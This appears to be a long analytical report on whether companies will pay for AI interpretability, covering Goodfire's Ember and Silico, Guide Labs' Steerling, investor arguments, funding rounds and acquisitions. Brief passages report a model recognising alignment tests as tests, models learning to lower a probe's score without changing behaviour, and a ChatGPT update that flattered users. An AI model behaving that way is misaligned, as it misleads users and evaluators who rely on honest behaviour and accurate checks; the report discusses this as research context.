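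In the refund case, the engineers should suppress a suspect feature on the original request rather than amplify it. If they amplify "reassuring upset people" and the agent starts promising refunds, they have shown that the feature can produce such promises, but not that it produced the one they are investigating. If the agent still promises the refund after they suppress the feature, that result is also hard to interpret, because a duplicate feature could have taken over.

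Balsam gave one successful example, a full mechanistic explanation of how models answer a single question. Transluce, a research group, has collected strange replies that models give consistently. For instance, models say yes when asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this answer to a single neuron, one of the model's basic computing units. The neuron's activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning it up corrected the answer and, by Balsam's account, changed nothing else.

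Even so, Balsam called steering "cheating" when a company uses it as a solution. Steering proves that a mechanism matters, but it leaves the badly trained neuron in place, and the developer would have to find and correct the next fault separately. He would prefer a model whose neuron had learned the right response during training. Goodfire has moved its products in the same direction.

### From Ember to Silico

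In December 2024 Goodfire opened Ember, which let developers send text to Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B on Goodfire's servers, see which features were active, and steer the model by changing them. A function called Auto Steer chose which features to change and by how much, based on a short description of the behaviour the developer wanted. Developers could also combine detection with steering. In a Goodfire demonstration, an application turned up the model's refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

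Ember suited application developers unusually well because they needed no graphics processors, labelled data or training in interpretability. However, they had to use one of the two Llama models. Goodfire named the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs among its early users.

In April 2025, Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* described Ember more broadly, as a "universal, model-agnostic platform" for discovering knowledge in models and shaping their behaviour. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its older research posts stating that the demonstration interface and API "have been deprecated". An API lets other software use a service, and companies deprecate one when they want customers to stop relying on it, usually before they shut it down.

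Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. That same month, its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a "model design environment" that the company used for its own research and deployed with selected customers. The announcement did not mention Ember. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of software interfaces, describes the company as consolidating its earlier work, including Ember, into a newer platform called Silico.

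Goodfire had technical reasons to move on, so its decision does not by itself show that developers would not pay to steer models. Steering had the faults that Balsam later described. Steering and detection also seemed to need different autoencoders. According to Goodfire, steering benefits from narrower, sparser ones in the middle of the model, while classification probably works better with broad ones near the beginning or end. A single hosted set of features would be a compromise for both uses. Outsiders would need Ember's usage and sales figures to tell whether weak demand mattered as well.

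That February, Goodfire set out its new direction, which it calls intentional design, in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire argues that developers should use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. In the essay's example, a developer trains a model on many texts in which it does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate all the time.

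To separate the two lessons, Goodfire's researchers estimated how strongly training on the text would affect each feature. They used the gradient, which measures how changes inside the model would affect its error on the text. For each feature, they took the dot product of the gradient with the feature's direction, multiplied it by the feature's strength, and averaged the result over the text. The features with the largest estimated effects included pirate speech, arithmetic, encouraging language, and sentences that begin with "So". The developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest.

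Goodfire found that deleting the part of the gradient for pirate speech does not stop a model from learning to talk like a pirate, because the model learns it by another route. A similar problem arises when developers train a model to lower its score on a probe, since the model can learn to lower the score without changing the behaviour. Goodfire instead runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training does not alter, and uses the resulting scores as rewards. The company used this approach to reduce a model's hallucinations and found that the probe still worked on the trained model.

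The essay describes several unsolved problems. Goodfire's methods can shape only relatively simple behaviours, and a feature's meaning may drift as training continues. Using interpretability to train a model also conflicts with safety testing, because the developer can no longer treat the same tools as an independent check on the model. Goodfire suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing.

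Intentional design is useful only to a company that trains a model or fine-tunes one, which means adjusting its parameters with further training. The airline could not have used it on a closed model, even if Goodfire had offered it for sale. Silico, which Goodfire introduced in April 2026, has the same kind of buyer. On Silico's product page, Goodfire asks visitors whether they are training or fine-tuning a model and offers "health checks" for faults such as undertraining.

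Silico differs from Ember mainly in that an AI agent does most of the research. When a user asks, for example, why a model fails on a certain kind of input, the agent suggests explanations, runs experiments on the model's internals, tries to disprove its own findings, and returns results that the user can trace back to the code. In its automatic research mode, it can work for a day or two without help. Balsam wants users to feel like a senior scientist with a hundred graduate students, so they still need to be able to recognise a bad experiment.

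The podcast's notes list only Anthropic and OpenAI models as available in Silico. These closed models must be the ones that drive the agent, since Goodfire's customers cannot read their activations and use Silico to study open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

### What Silico costs

Goodfire at first required customers to request access. By the time of the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode, it was charging $1,000 a month. The host, Nathan Labenz, describes this in his written introduction as the price per seat for enterprise customers, while the show notes list it as the price of an individual subscription.

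The subscription includes credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Users can also exchange credits for time on Goodfire's graphics processors, or connect their own at no extra charge. New customers paid half price for the first two months, and Goodfire offered grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

At that rate each experiment costs roughly $23 to $46, close to the $7 to $45 that LangChain estimates for one run of Engine, its tool for diagnosing failures in traces. The monthly fee also falls within the $346 to $2,911 that the airline would pay for traces. So an airline could afford Silico, but it would need its own model and someone who could use the results.

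Goodfire's low price of $1,000 a month is weak evidence of what customers think interpretability is worth. Balsam said that the company was not making significant money at that price and hoped to reduce it as the agent became cheaper to run. Labenz put the price of Goodfire's other service, research projects staffed by its own employees, at up to seven figures. Balsam expects the company to keep selling both. If the projects bring in most of the revenue, Goodfire's customers are mainly paying for scarce expertise, and the software may be less important to them.

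### Guide Labs and models built to be interpretable

Goodfire examines models that others have already trained. The start-up Guide Labs thinks this is the wrong place to begin. *Interpretable Intelligence*, by its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), argues that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer.

Guide Labs therefore trained a model with labelled concepts inside it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the model divides its internal representation into about 33,000 concepts that the company defined in advance, about 100,000 that the model learned by itself, and a residual for everything else. The model then adds up contributions from these parts to score each possible token:

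score of a token = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

Suppose the airline used Steerling and the token "90" received a score of 8. Of this, 5 might come from a concept for refund rules, 2 from a concept for a reassuring tone, and 1 from the residual. If the correct token scored 7, with no contribution from the reassuring tone, suppressing that concept would lower "90" to 6 and correct the answer. With an ordinary model, engineers must train an autoencoder to find such concepts, and it only approximates the activations. Steerling's breakdown is exact because the model computes each score by adding these contributions.

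However, the breakdown is exact only for the last step. It would show that a concept for a reassuring tone helped to produce "90", but not how the earlier layers activated that concept in response to the customer's message. The engineers would still need the kind of experiments that Goodfire's customers run to find that out. Many of the 100,000 learned concepts may also be hard to name.

Guide Labs tested whether the model uses its concepts. On text held back from training, the concepts accounted for over 84% of the contribution to token scores, and removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard tests. The model also detected its predefined concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that when given one passage with a concept and one without, it scored the passage containing the concept higher about 96% of the time.

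It is less clear how much this design reduces capability. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average score over seven benchmarks was higher than those of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which took more computing power to train. Both date from 2023, so they are an easy standard for a 2026 model. According to AIChief's *Guide Labs Unveils Truly Interpretable LLM*, the company claims about 90% of the capability of current state-of-the-art models, but its benchmark comparison could support that only for models of similar size. Because the compared models also differ in data and design, Guide Labs would have to test Steerling against an otherwise identical model without the concepts to measure their effect on capability.

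Anyone can download the base version of Steerling-8B. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige) describes running it on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine. Clarity, the product Guide Labs built on the model, is available only by invitation. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents it as a research preview and invites companies to become partners, but doesn't give a price.

Clarity looks like an ordinary chatbot with an extra panel. When users click on part of a reply, they see the concepts that contributed to it and the passages of training data that most resemble it. Resemblance does not prove that a passage influenced the reply, because the model might have written the same words without seeing that passage. Users can also search for a concept and turn it up or down. Plant and Guo asked about African fauna, amplified "Marine Sea Life", and got an answer about fish.

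They concede that a better prompt could often do the same, and see more value in suppressing concepts. In their example, the model described a computer scientist in male terms until they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". They conclude that the chatbot would be safer to use in hiring, but one gender-neutral description is poor evidence for that, since a model can avoid saying "he" and still rank women's applications lower. A recruiter would need to compare the model's decisions on matched applications from men and women.

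The larger obstacle for most buyers is that they would have to adopt Guide Labs' model. An airline that depends on a much more capable model to handle complicated bookings is unlikely to replace it with an 8-billion-parameter one to get better explanations. Clarity may suit narrower jobs where a small model is good enough and someone has to justify each answer.

### The access limit

A closed model's activations stay on the provider's machines, so the airline cannot record them, however much instrumentation it adds to its own software. The same is true of an open-weight model if the airline rents it from a hosting company that returns only text.

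| Product or service | Internal signals available to the customer | Who could use it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ember | Features of two Llama models | Deprecated in February 2026 |
| Silico | Activations, features and training effects in models whose parameters the user has | Subscribers, at $1,000 a month |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts and their contributions to each reply | Anyone who can run it |
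| Clarity | The same concepts, through a chat window | Invited users |
| Ordinary closed-model interface | No activations; sometimes token probabilities | Any paying developer |

Token probabilities are the closest thing to an internal signal that developers have been able to get from a closed model. They show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and OpenAI has for years let developers request them for some of its models. The airline might learn from them that "90" was only slightly more likely than the correct answer. That would be a useful warning, but the probabilities are the final result of the computation and reveal little about how the model reached it.

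If Balsam is right that Anthropic and Google already run probes on customers' requests, both could in principle return a score with each reply without handing over activations. For now, the customer may notice only that a weaker model has answered. The probes Balsam described also target the provider's own concerns, such as dangerous cyberattacks, and would not detect an invented refund policy.

An airline that wants full access can move to an open-weight model and run it itself. Balsam argued that the gap between these models and closed ones has narrowed considerably, and said that Goodfire has repeated some of its research on models as large as Kimi K3. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, which requires at least 13 graphics processors with 80 GB each. A company would rarely set up that much hardware just to investigate a bad refund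 promise. Companies that already run their own models for other reasons, such as privacy or cost, can add interpretability much more cheaply.

The airline could instead keep its closed model and run each finished reply through a small open-weight model, with a probe on the small model's activations. Goodfire did something similar with Ember, using three of Llama's features to classify the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. Such a monitor might be cheaper than an LLM judge. But it reads only the small model's activations, so the airline could use it to help catch the false promise but not to find out why the closed model made it.

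## Arguments over whether companies will pay to understand models

A company that runs its own open-weight model can read the model's activations, but it still needs a reason to pay someone to explain them. Goodfire, its investors and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argue that companies have one. Their argument depends on three premises: unexplained failures are expensive, understanding a model's internals lets a company fix those failures, and the fix is worth more than it costs.

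Nearly everyone who makes this case stands to profit if it is true, and they are closely connected. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, and Goodfire included Amodei's endorsement in the announcement. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, describes its ties to both companies in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Menlo runs a fund jointly with Anthropic, that fund had already backed Goodfire's seed round, and the Menlo partner who wrote the post joined Goodfire's board. The views of Amodei, Menlo and Goodfire are therefore closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

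### Costly failures and what would fix them

AI failures cost companies money, but the investors' examples don't show that companies need interpretability to avoid them. Salesforce Ventures' *AI Needs Interpretability* (2026) cites a UBS survey of 130 IT executives, who named unclear return on investment more often than any other obstacle to adopting AI. Salesforce Ventures says returns are unclear because customers can't steer their models reliably, but this is the firm's "own observation", not a finding of the survey. Contrary Research's profile of Goodfire mentions that Google lost $100 billion in market value in early 2023 after its Bard chatbot gave a wrong answer. The answer appeared in a Google advertisement, so a fact-checker could have prevented the loss.

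Amodei has a better argument, because it concerns applications that companies never build. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that companies keep AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on a model's behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable, which rules out models that can't be explained. A supplier that could explain its model's decisions would open up these markets. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations highly.

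He doesn't name a customer who has asked for this, and the passage is partly meant to push competitors, whom he tells to invest in interpretability themselves if they dislike the prospect. Lenders can also avoid the mortgage problem. American law requires them to give a refused applicant specific reasons, which they can do if they use a language model only to read the documents and a simple scoring formula to make the decision.

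The second premise, that companies need to look inside a model to fix it, is more doubtful. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, said in the company's Series A announcement that nobody understands how models fail, "so no one knows how to fix them". Investors at DFJ Growth make a less absolute claim in *Goodfire: Interpreting the AI Black Box*. They say developers can only work on a model from outside, by rewording its instructions and filtering its replies, while "hoping the inside cooperates".

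Both sides cite an April 2025 OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive decisions. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Ho points out that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was "off" before the release. He argues that with good debugging tools, they might have traced that impression to a specific change in the model and stopped the update. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). As far as the public knows, people noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts's concession has some credibility because he calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas and wrote this for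 a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

The incident shows that Ho was wrong to claim no one knows how to fix such failures, but his narrower point about the release holds. OpenAI's testers suspected a problem and had no quick way to check. We can only guess whether interpretability would have given them one, since the tools Ho describes did not yet exist. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from the same year, he said Goodfire hadn't "quite cracked" precise edits without side effects.

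### Whether the gain exceeds the price

The third premise is about money, and here it is easy to make the wrong comparison. A company should compare an explanation with the next-best remedy, not with doing nothing. Suppose mistakes cost it L dollars a year, cheaper measures prevent a share s of that loss, and an explanation would prevent a share e of what remains. The explanation is worth its annual cost, C, only if

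e × (1 − s) × L > C

Suppose false refund promises cost the airline $200,000 a year. Better instructions and a second model that checks replies prevent 80% of the loss, leaving $40,000. To reduce the rest, the airline subscribes to Silico for $12,000 a year and spends another $100,000 on half an engineer's time. Even if this eliminated every remaining mistake, the airline would be spending $112,000 to save $40,000. To break even, its original loss would have to be $560,000, or $1.12 million if the explanations prevented only half of the remaining mistakes. These numbers are invented, and they exclude the cost of moving to an open-weight model.

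The engineer costs far more than the software, so a cheaper subscription would barely change the result. Goodfire is betting with Silico that a research agent can do the engineer's work, which would change the result a great deal. The formula also shows why investors talk about medicine and finance, where L is large and the mistakes left after cheap fixes can be the worst ones.

Model developers have more to gain. When a developer repairs a fault, every customer benefits, so it can spread the cost across all of them. Developers also pay for training runs before they know what the model will learn, which is why Goodfire, in its essay on intentional design, calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". If interpretability prevented one failed run, the savings could pay for a large research team. This argument seems sound to me only to the extent that the tools work, and it implies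 a market of perhaps a few dozen large customers plus the companies that fine-tune models.

Menlo's partner writes that people will not be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives, just as nobody would want to fly in a plane without knowing how the autopilot behaves. But very few passengers know how an autopilot works. They rely on engineers and regulators who do. If the comparison holds, developers and whoever certifies their models will pay for explanations, while the companies that use the models, like airlines, will buy ones that have been certified.

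### Why application developers may not need the mechanism

An application developer can usually rewrite a prompt, restrict a tool or switch to another model, then rerun its tests, without changing the model's internals. Goodfire itself concedes, in a footnote to its essay on intentional design, that a developer could stop a model learning to talk like a pirate by other means, such as training it on paired answers with and without pirate speech. Goodfire's Ho also told Sequoia that it is "relatively easy" to remove much of the propaganda from a DeepSeek model with further training.

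The freedom to switch models also weakens demand. IVP's *LangChain*, a post by the investor that led LangChain's Series B, attributes much of the company's appeal to neutrality, because its tools support more than 70 model providers and don't tie customers to one. IVP has a financial interest in praising LangChain, just as Menlo does in praising Goodfire. Still, if customers value the ability to switch, they have less reason to study any one model. A set of refund tests is still useful after a switch, but a map of the old model's features may not be. Ho says that similar circuits (groups of features that work together) tend to develop in different networks. If that were true of faults as well, some of the map would still apply to the new model.

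Behavioural tests may also be enough. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on a massive programme of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects the tests to break down as the stakes rise.

Developers already see signs of this. Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers discovered this by suppressing that recognition inside the model. An airline has much less to fear, because it can test its agent with questions copied from real customers, which the agent would struggle to tell from live traffic.

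Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the best reason I know for wanting the mechanism anyway. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which states his personal views, he compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. Gao adds that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. But programmers have shipped a great deal of software by debugging with printed messages, and traces are a much better version of them.

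Roelof Botha of Sequoia put a similar objection to Ho, saying that people made good use of medicines and engines long before they understood them. Ho replied that early steam engines blew up, and that thermodynamics later made them safer and led to huge innovations. He also granted that treating the engine as a black box had been enough to start the Industrial Revolution. His reply is a reasonable argument about safety, but on demand it supports Botha's side, because mine owners and factories bought steam engines for decades before thermodynamics was developed.

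### Is an explanation attainable?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that interpretability tools can exist in the form their advocates describe. They compare models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model consists of terabytes of numbers, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. They argue that if so short a description captured the model's behaviour, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place.

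A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and the critics think it will leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. This part of the critique matters most commercially, because prompt changes and checks will deal with an airline's common mistakes and leave mostly unusual failures for interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to different kinds in another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and the components they found did worse when the format of the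 task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from these and other cases that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

They would move the effort to representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge either. Representation engineering also reads and alters activations, so the critique applies to mechanistic explanation and is compatible with a healthy market for probes and steering.

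Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of reductionism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms, with no single correct level. An explanation of a model can likewise use large components, and researchers should judge it by whether it helps them predict and intervene. On this view, a developer can explain why a model promised a refund without summarizing the entire model.

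Ho and Potts both respond to the comparison with natural systems. Biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they can afford. This advantage gives researchers data, but the difficulty Hendrycks and Hiscott describe is in summarising it.

Gao offers evidence of progress on that difficulty. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that training bigger models with fewer connections made them more capable and their circuits simpler, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between capability and simplicity.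 However, the team trained these models specially to be interpretable and tested them on simple tasks. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. A commenter on his post objects that people cannot fully understand an AI system, because it contains more detail than a person can hold.

Barez and colleagues list limits that probably matter more to a buyer. Researchers may find one computation that contributed to an answer and miss others. Most current methods for tracing circuits also explain only a single token, so the airline could use them to help explain "90", but they would be much less useful for a conversation in which the agent's own replies gradually led it to make an exception.

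Goodfire's business no longer depends on companies paying to understand models. Ho predicted in 2025 that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028. In its February 2026 essay on intentional design, the company said it could make useful progress without a complete mechanistic understanding, and proposed judging interpretability by whether it makes training produce the desired results. A customer who pays for a better model on those terms may never ask for an explanation of how it works.

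### Four reasons why sales might be low

Companies might spend little on interpretability for at least four reasons: they may not want to understand their models, they may want to but lack access to the activations, the methods may not be good enough yet, or a cheaper alternative may meet their needs. Each reason leads to a different forecast. Better methods would not create demand at a company that doesn't want to understand its models, but a company that only lacks access could become a customer as soon as its model provider offered internal signals.

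| Reason for low sales | Purchases to expect if it is right | Purchases that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No wish for understanding | Companies leave even free, working tools unused, or use them only for alarms | Customers renew contracts for causal accounts and base decisions on them |
| No access to activations | Sales concentrate among companies that train or host models; closed-model customers buy internal signals once providers offer them | Companies with full access buy no more than those without |
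| Immature methods | Many trials and few renewals; customers hire researchers more than they buy software; sales rise as methods improve | Methods improve markedly and former trial customers stay away |
| Cheaper substitutes | Customers buy internal tools only for problems where text-based checks fail or cost more | Customers choose internal tools where a cheaper check works as well |

If the airline uses a closed model and buys only traces, any of the four reasons could explain its choice. The choices of companies that host open-weight models are better evidence, but these companies' needs may differ from those of other companies. For example, a bank that hosts a model for privacy may also face stricter auditors.

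Lack of interest and a cheaper substitute are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because in both cases the company buys only an LLM judge. Price changes can help. If the substitute is the reason, companies should adopt an interpretability tool when it becomes cheaper than the judge or catches more mistakes. But they might use it only as an alarm, so it also matters whether they investigate the cause of an alert or just block the reply.

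The reasons can also differ between buyers. Google DeepMind, like other developers, has complete access to its models and plainly wants to understand them, so neither a lack of access nor a lack of interest explains why its interpretability team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that this goal still feels far out of reach. They also regret spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders without testing them on practical tasks, and say they learned little in the first six months about whether the method would work as they hoped.

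That points to immature methods, but simple substitutes also contributed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test recognition, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a really boring technique that works. A laboratory that switches from circuits to probes still pays for access to a model's internals, but uses it for detection rather than explanation.

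### Research that non-profits give away

Low sales could also understate the value of interpretability if much of it comes from findings that anyone can use. Suppose it costs $300,000 to discover why a popular open-weight model invents policies, and the answer would save each of 50 companies $20,000. The research is worth $1 million, but no company would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish. Economists call such findings public goods and expect markets to supply too few of them.

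Amodei used the same term in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that interpretability had no commercial value for about the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, but that the company paid for the research and published all of it because understanding models "is a public good that benefits everyone". Weeks later, he promised in his essay to turn interpretability into an advantage over competitors. Anthropic can do both by publishing general methods and keeping what it learns about its own products private, but only the private knowledge gives it something to sell.

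Transluce is a non-profit that releases tools and findings publicly. Its collection of strange replies led a Goodfire researcher to the neuron that made a model miscount drinks. A finding like this can help any developer whose model makes the same mistake, even if the developer has never given Transluce money. According to the public-good argument, customers will underpay for this kind of work.

The existence of a non-profit doesn't prove that companies underpay for interpretability research because they can get it free. Donors may value the research more than companies would even if companies couldn't get it free. Donors may also want the work to be independent, since outsiders have more reason to trust a report on a developer's model when the developer isn't paying for it. Ho guessed in July 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked full-time on interpretability. Underpayment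 would explain such a small number, but so would the poor returns that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe.

Better evidence for the public-good argument would be companies that rely heavily on free findings and report what those findings saved them, or developers that agreed to share the cost of a study none would fund alone. Even then, the argument would apply only to knowledge that many companies can use. When the airline investigates its own fine-tuned refund agent, it can keep the results to itself, and competitors gain little by waiting for them. The public-good argument therefore can't explain why the airline would decline to pay for that investigation.

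## What investors, acquirers and customers have paid

In October 2025 investors valued LangChain, which makes the tracing platform LangSmith, at $1.25 billion. Four months later a different group of investors valued Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, at the same amount. LangChain had thousands of companies on its platform and probably more than $12 million a year in revenue, while Goodfire had not published a customer count or a revenue figure. Investors were plainly not basing these valuations on current sales, so investment has to be counted separately from customer spending when measuring demand.

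### Investors' money

LangChain was valued at $200 million when it raised money in 2024, according to *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (Goldman, 2025). In November 2026, it raised another $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $460 million (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). Braintrust's chief executive, Ankur Goyal, told Axios (2026) that the company's $80 million round valued it at $800 million, including the new money. Arize AI (2025) called its $70 million round the largest investment ever in AI observability, but a larger one followed within eight months.

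| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation, where known | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | LangChain | $25m | $200m | Sequoia Capital |
| August 2024 | Goodfire | $7m | – | Lightspeed |
| February 2025 | Arize | $70m | – | Adams Street Partners |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | $50m | $200m | Menlo Ventures |
| October 2025 | LangChain | $125m | $1.25bn | IVP |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | $150m | $1.25bn | B Capital |
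| February 2026 | Braintrust | $80m | $800m | Iconiq |
| November 2026 | LangChain | $300m | $3bn | CapitalG |

In these rounds, the three companies that sell tracing and evaluation tools raised $600 million, half of it in LangChain's latest round, and Goodfire raised $207 million. Before that LangChain round, the three had raised $300 million to Goodfire's $207 million, a surprisingly narrow gap given how few companies can use Goodfire's tools.

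LangChain's $3 billion valuation is the price per share in its November round multiplied by the total number of shares. Investors in that round paid $300 million for roughly a tenth of the company. Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which let them recover their money in a sale before founders and employees get anything. If all of LangChain's investors have that right, they would get back at least the $460 million they put in even if the company sold for $1.5 billion, half its valuation.

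A high valuation can make sense even if the company will probably fail. A start-up with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $30 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $3 billion. Tom Loverro, who led IVP's investment in LangChain, told Goldman that the company could become as successful as Datadog or the security firm CrowdStrike. An investor who believes that can pay a lot for shares without expecting much revenue from today's customers. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to Goodfire, whose investors are betting on what interpretability may become.

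Some investors back both traces and interpretability, so the totals do not represent a contest between the two. DFJ Growth and Salesforce Ventures joined Goodfire's round in February 2026 and LangChain's nine months later. The evidence of demand for interpretability comes almost entirely from Goodfire. Of the rivals that Contrary Research listed in 2025, Tilde had raised $8 million and Wisent no more than £500,000.

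Some of LangChain's investors are also customers. LangChain (2025) named the venture arms of ServiceNow, Workday, Cisco, Datadog and Databricks among the new investors in its October 2025 round, and described many of the new investors as existing customers or partners. A company that already uses a product knows more about it than most investors do, so its decision to invest is a good sign. But investing also gives it a financial reason to praise the product and keep using it. If a customer invested $5 million and spent $500,000 a year on LangSmith, its investment would equal ten years of its own payments.

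Datadog invested in both LangChain and Arize despite selling a competing product. It may have wanted to profit if customers preferred a specialist, or to get an early look at companies it might later buy. Either would be a reason to invest even if the two companies had little revenue today.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, an interpretability company, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information, in talks that involved OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That is the highest price anyone has reportedly considered in either market. It would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation and more than LangChain's November valuation.

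Goodfire's product sales could not plausibly justify such a price. A subscription to Silico, its research tool, costs $1,000 a month, so $5 billion would equal a year's income from more than 400,000 subscriptions. OpenAI must have been interested mainly in the company's researchers and what they might discover.

One of those researchers, Nick Cammarata, previously worked at OpenAI. The companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Before joining Goodfire, Cammarata endorsed it in Deng's announcement of its seed round, where he described a "critical gap" between frontier research and the practical use of interpretability.

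These talks are good evidence that a model developer can strongly want interpretability. OpenAI already had interpretability researchers and full access to its own models. But misdiagnosing that summer's security breaches could have led to more, and OpenAI had to decide whether to trust a model it had already built into its products and research.

OpenAI considered paying this price but had not bought Goodfire by 16 November, when OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. A purchase might also have shrunk the market, because OpenAI could have kept the researchers for its own models and ended sales to other companies. That would have left interpretability with one enthusiastic customer and fewer suppliers. Anthropic would have profited as a Goodfire shareholder, but one of its main competitors would have gained the staff.

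### Tracing companies join larger businesses

Buyers have completed or agreed at least five acquisitions of companies that monitor or evaluate AI since early 2025.

| Date | Company | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Weights & Biases | CoreWeave | Renting out computers for AI | – |
| January 2026 | Langfuse | ClickHouse | Databases | – |
| March 2026 | Helicone | Mintlify | Software documentation | – |
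| April 2026 | Galileo | Cisco | Networking equipment and software | – |
| August 2026 (agreed) | Arize | Dynatrace | Monitoring software | $915m |

The Arize deal is the best evidence that these products are valuable. Dynatrace (2026) agreed to pay $915 million for Arize, of which about $815 million is cash, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Dynatrace. The rest is share awards for Arize employees who join Dynatrace, replacing the awards they already held. Unlike investors in a funding round, Dynatrace is buying the whole company, and it can't recover the price if customers don't buy the products.

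Dynatrace says it wants to use its purchase to connect the behaviour of models and agents with application performance, graphics processor use and server health, so that engineers can debug their systems. Someone investigating a slow refund agent could then see whether the cause was the model, a tool or an overloaded machine. Dynatrace's customers already look for causes this way in ordinary software.

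ClickHouse had two further reasons to buy Langfuse. It was already using the product to monitor its own data agent, and Langfuse runs entirely on ClickHouse's database (ClickHouse, 2026). Any company that installs Langfuse on its own machines therefore installs ClickHouse's database too, and may later pay ClickHouse to run or support it. ClickHouse can make money from Langfuse even if most users never pay for traces, which probably helps explain why it promised to keep the core code open.

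In the same announcement, Walid Mehanna, the chief data and AI officer at Merck, a Langfuse customer, says that companies will trust generative AI only when they can see "what's happening under the hood". He then says that Langfuse tracks every prompt, response, cost and delay for Merck. All of that is visible from outside the model, so if Merck is satisfied with it, its idea of looking under the hood doesn't require interpretability.

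*Two Acquisitions Deep, Two Still Standing* (2026), an article on open-source tracing tools, reports that Mintlify bought Helicone in March 2026 and that Helicone's founders moved on to building "AI knowledge infrastructure". Helicone's service went into maintenance mode, so it still gets security updates, bug fixes and support for new models, but probably little other development. Mintlify seems to have wanted the team more than the tracing business.

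The article compared four open-source products and found that two of them, Opik and Arize's Phoenix, still belonged to independent companies. Its author checked the figures on 10 August. Dynatrace announced its agreement with Arize three days later, leaving only Opik, which Comet owns.

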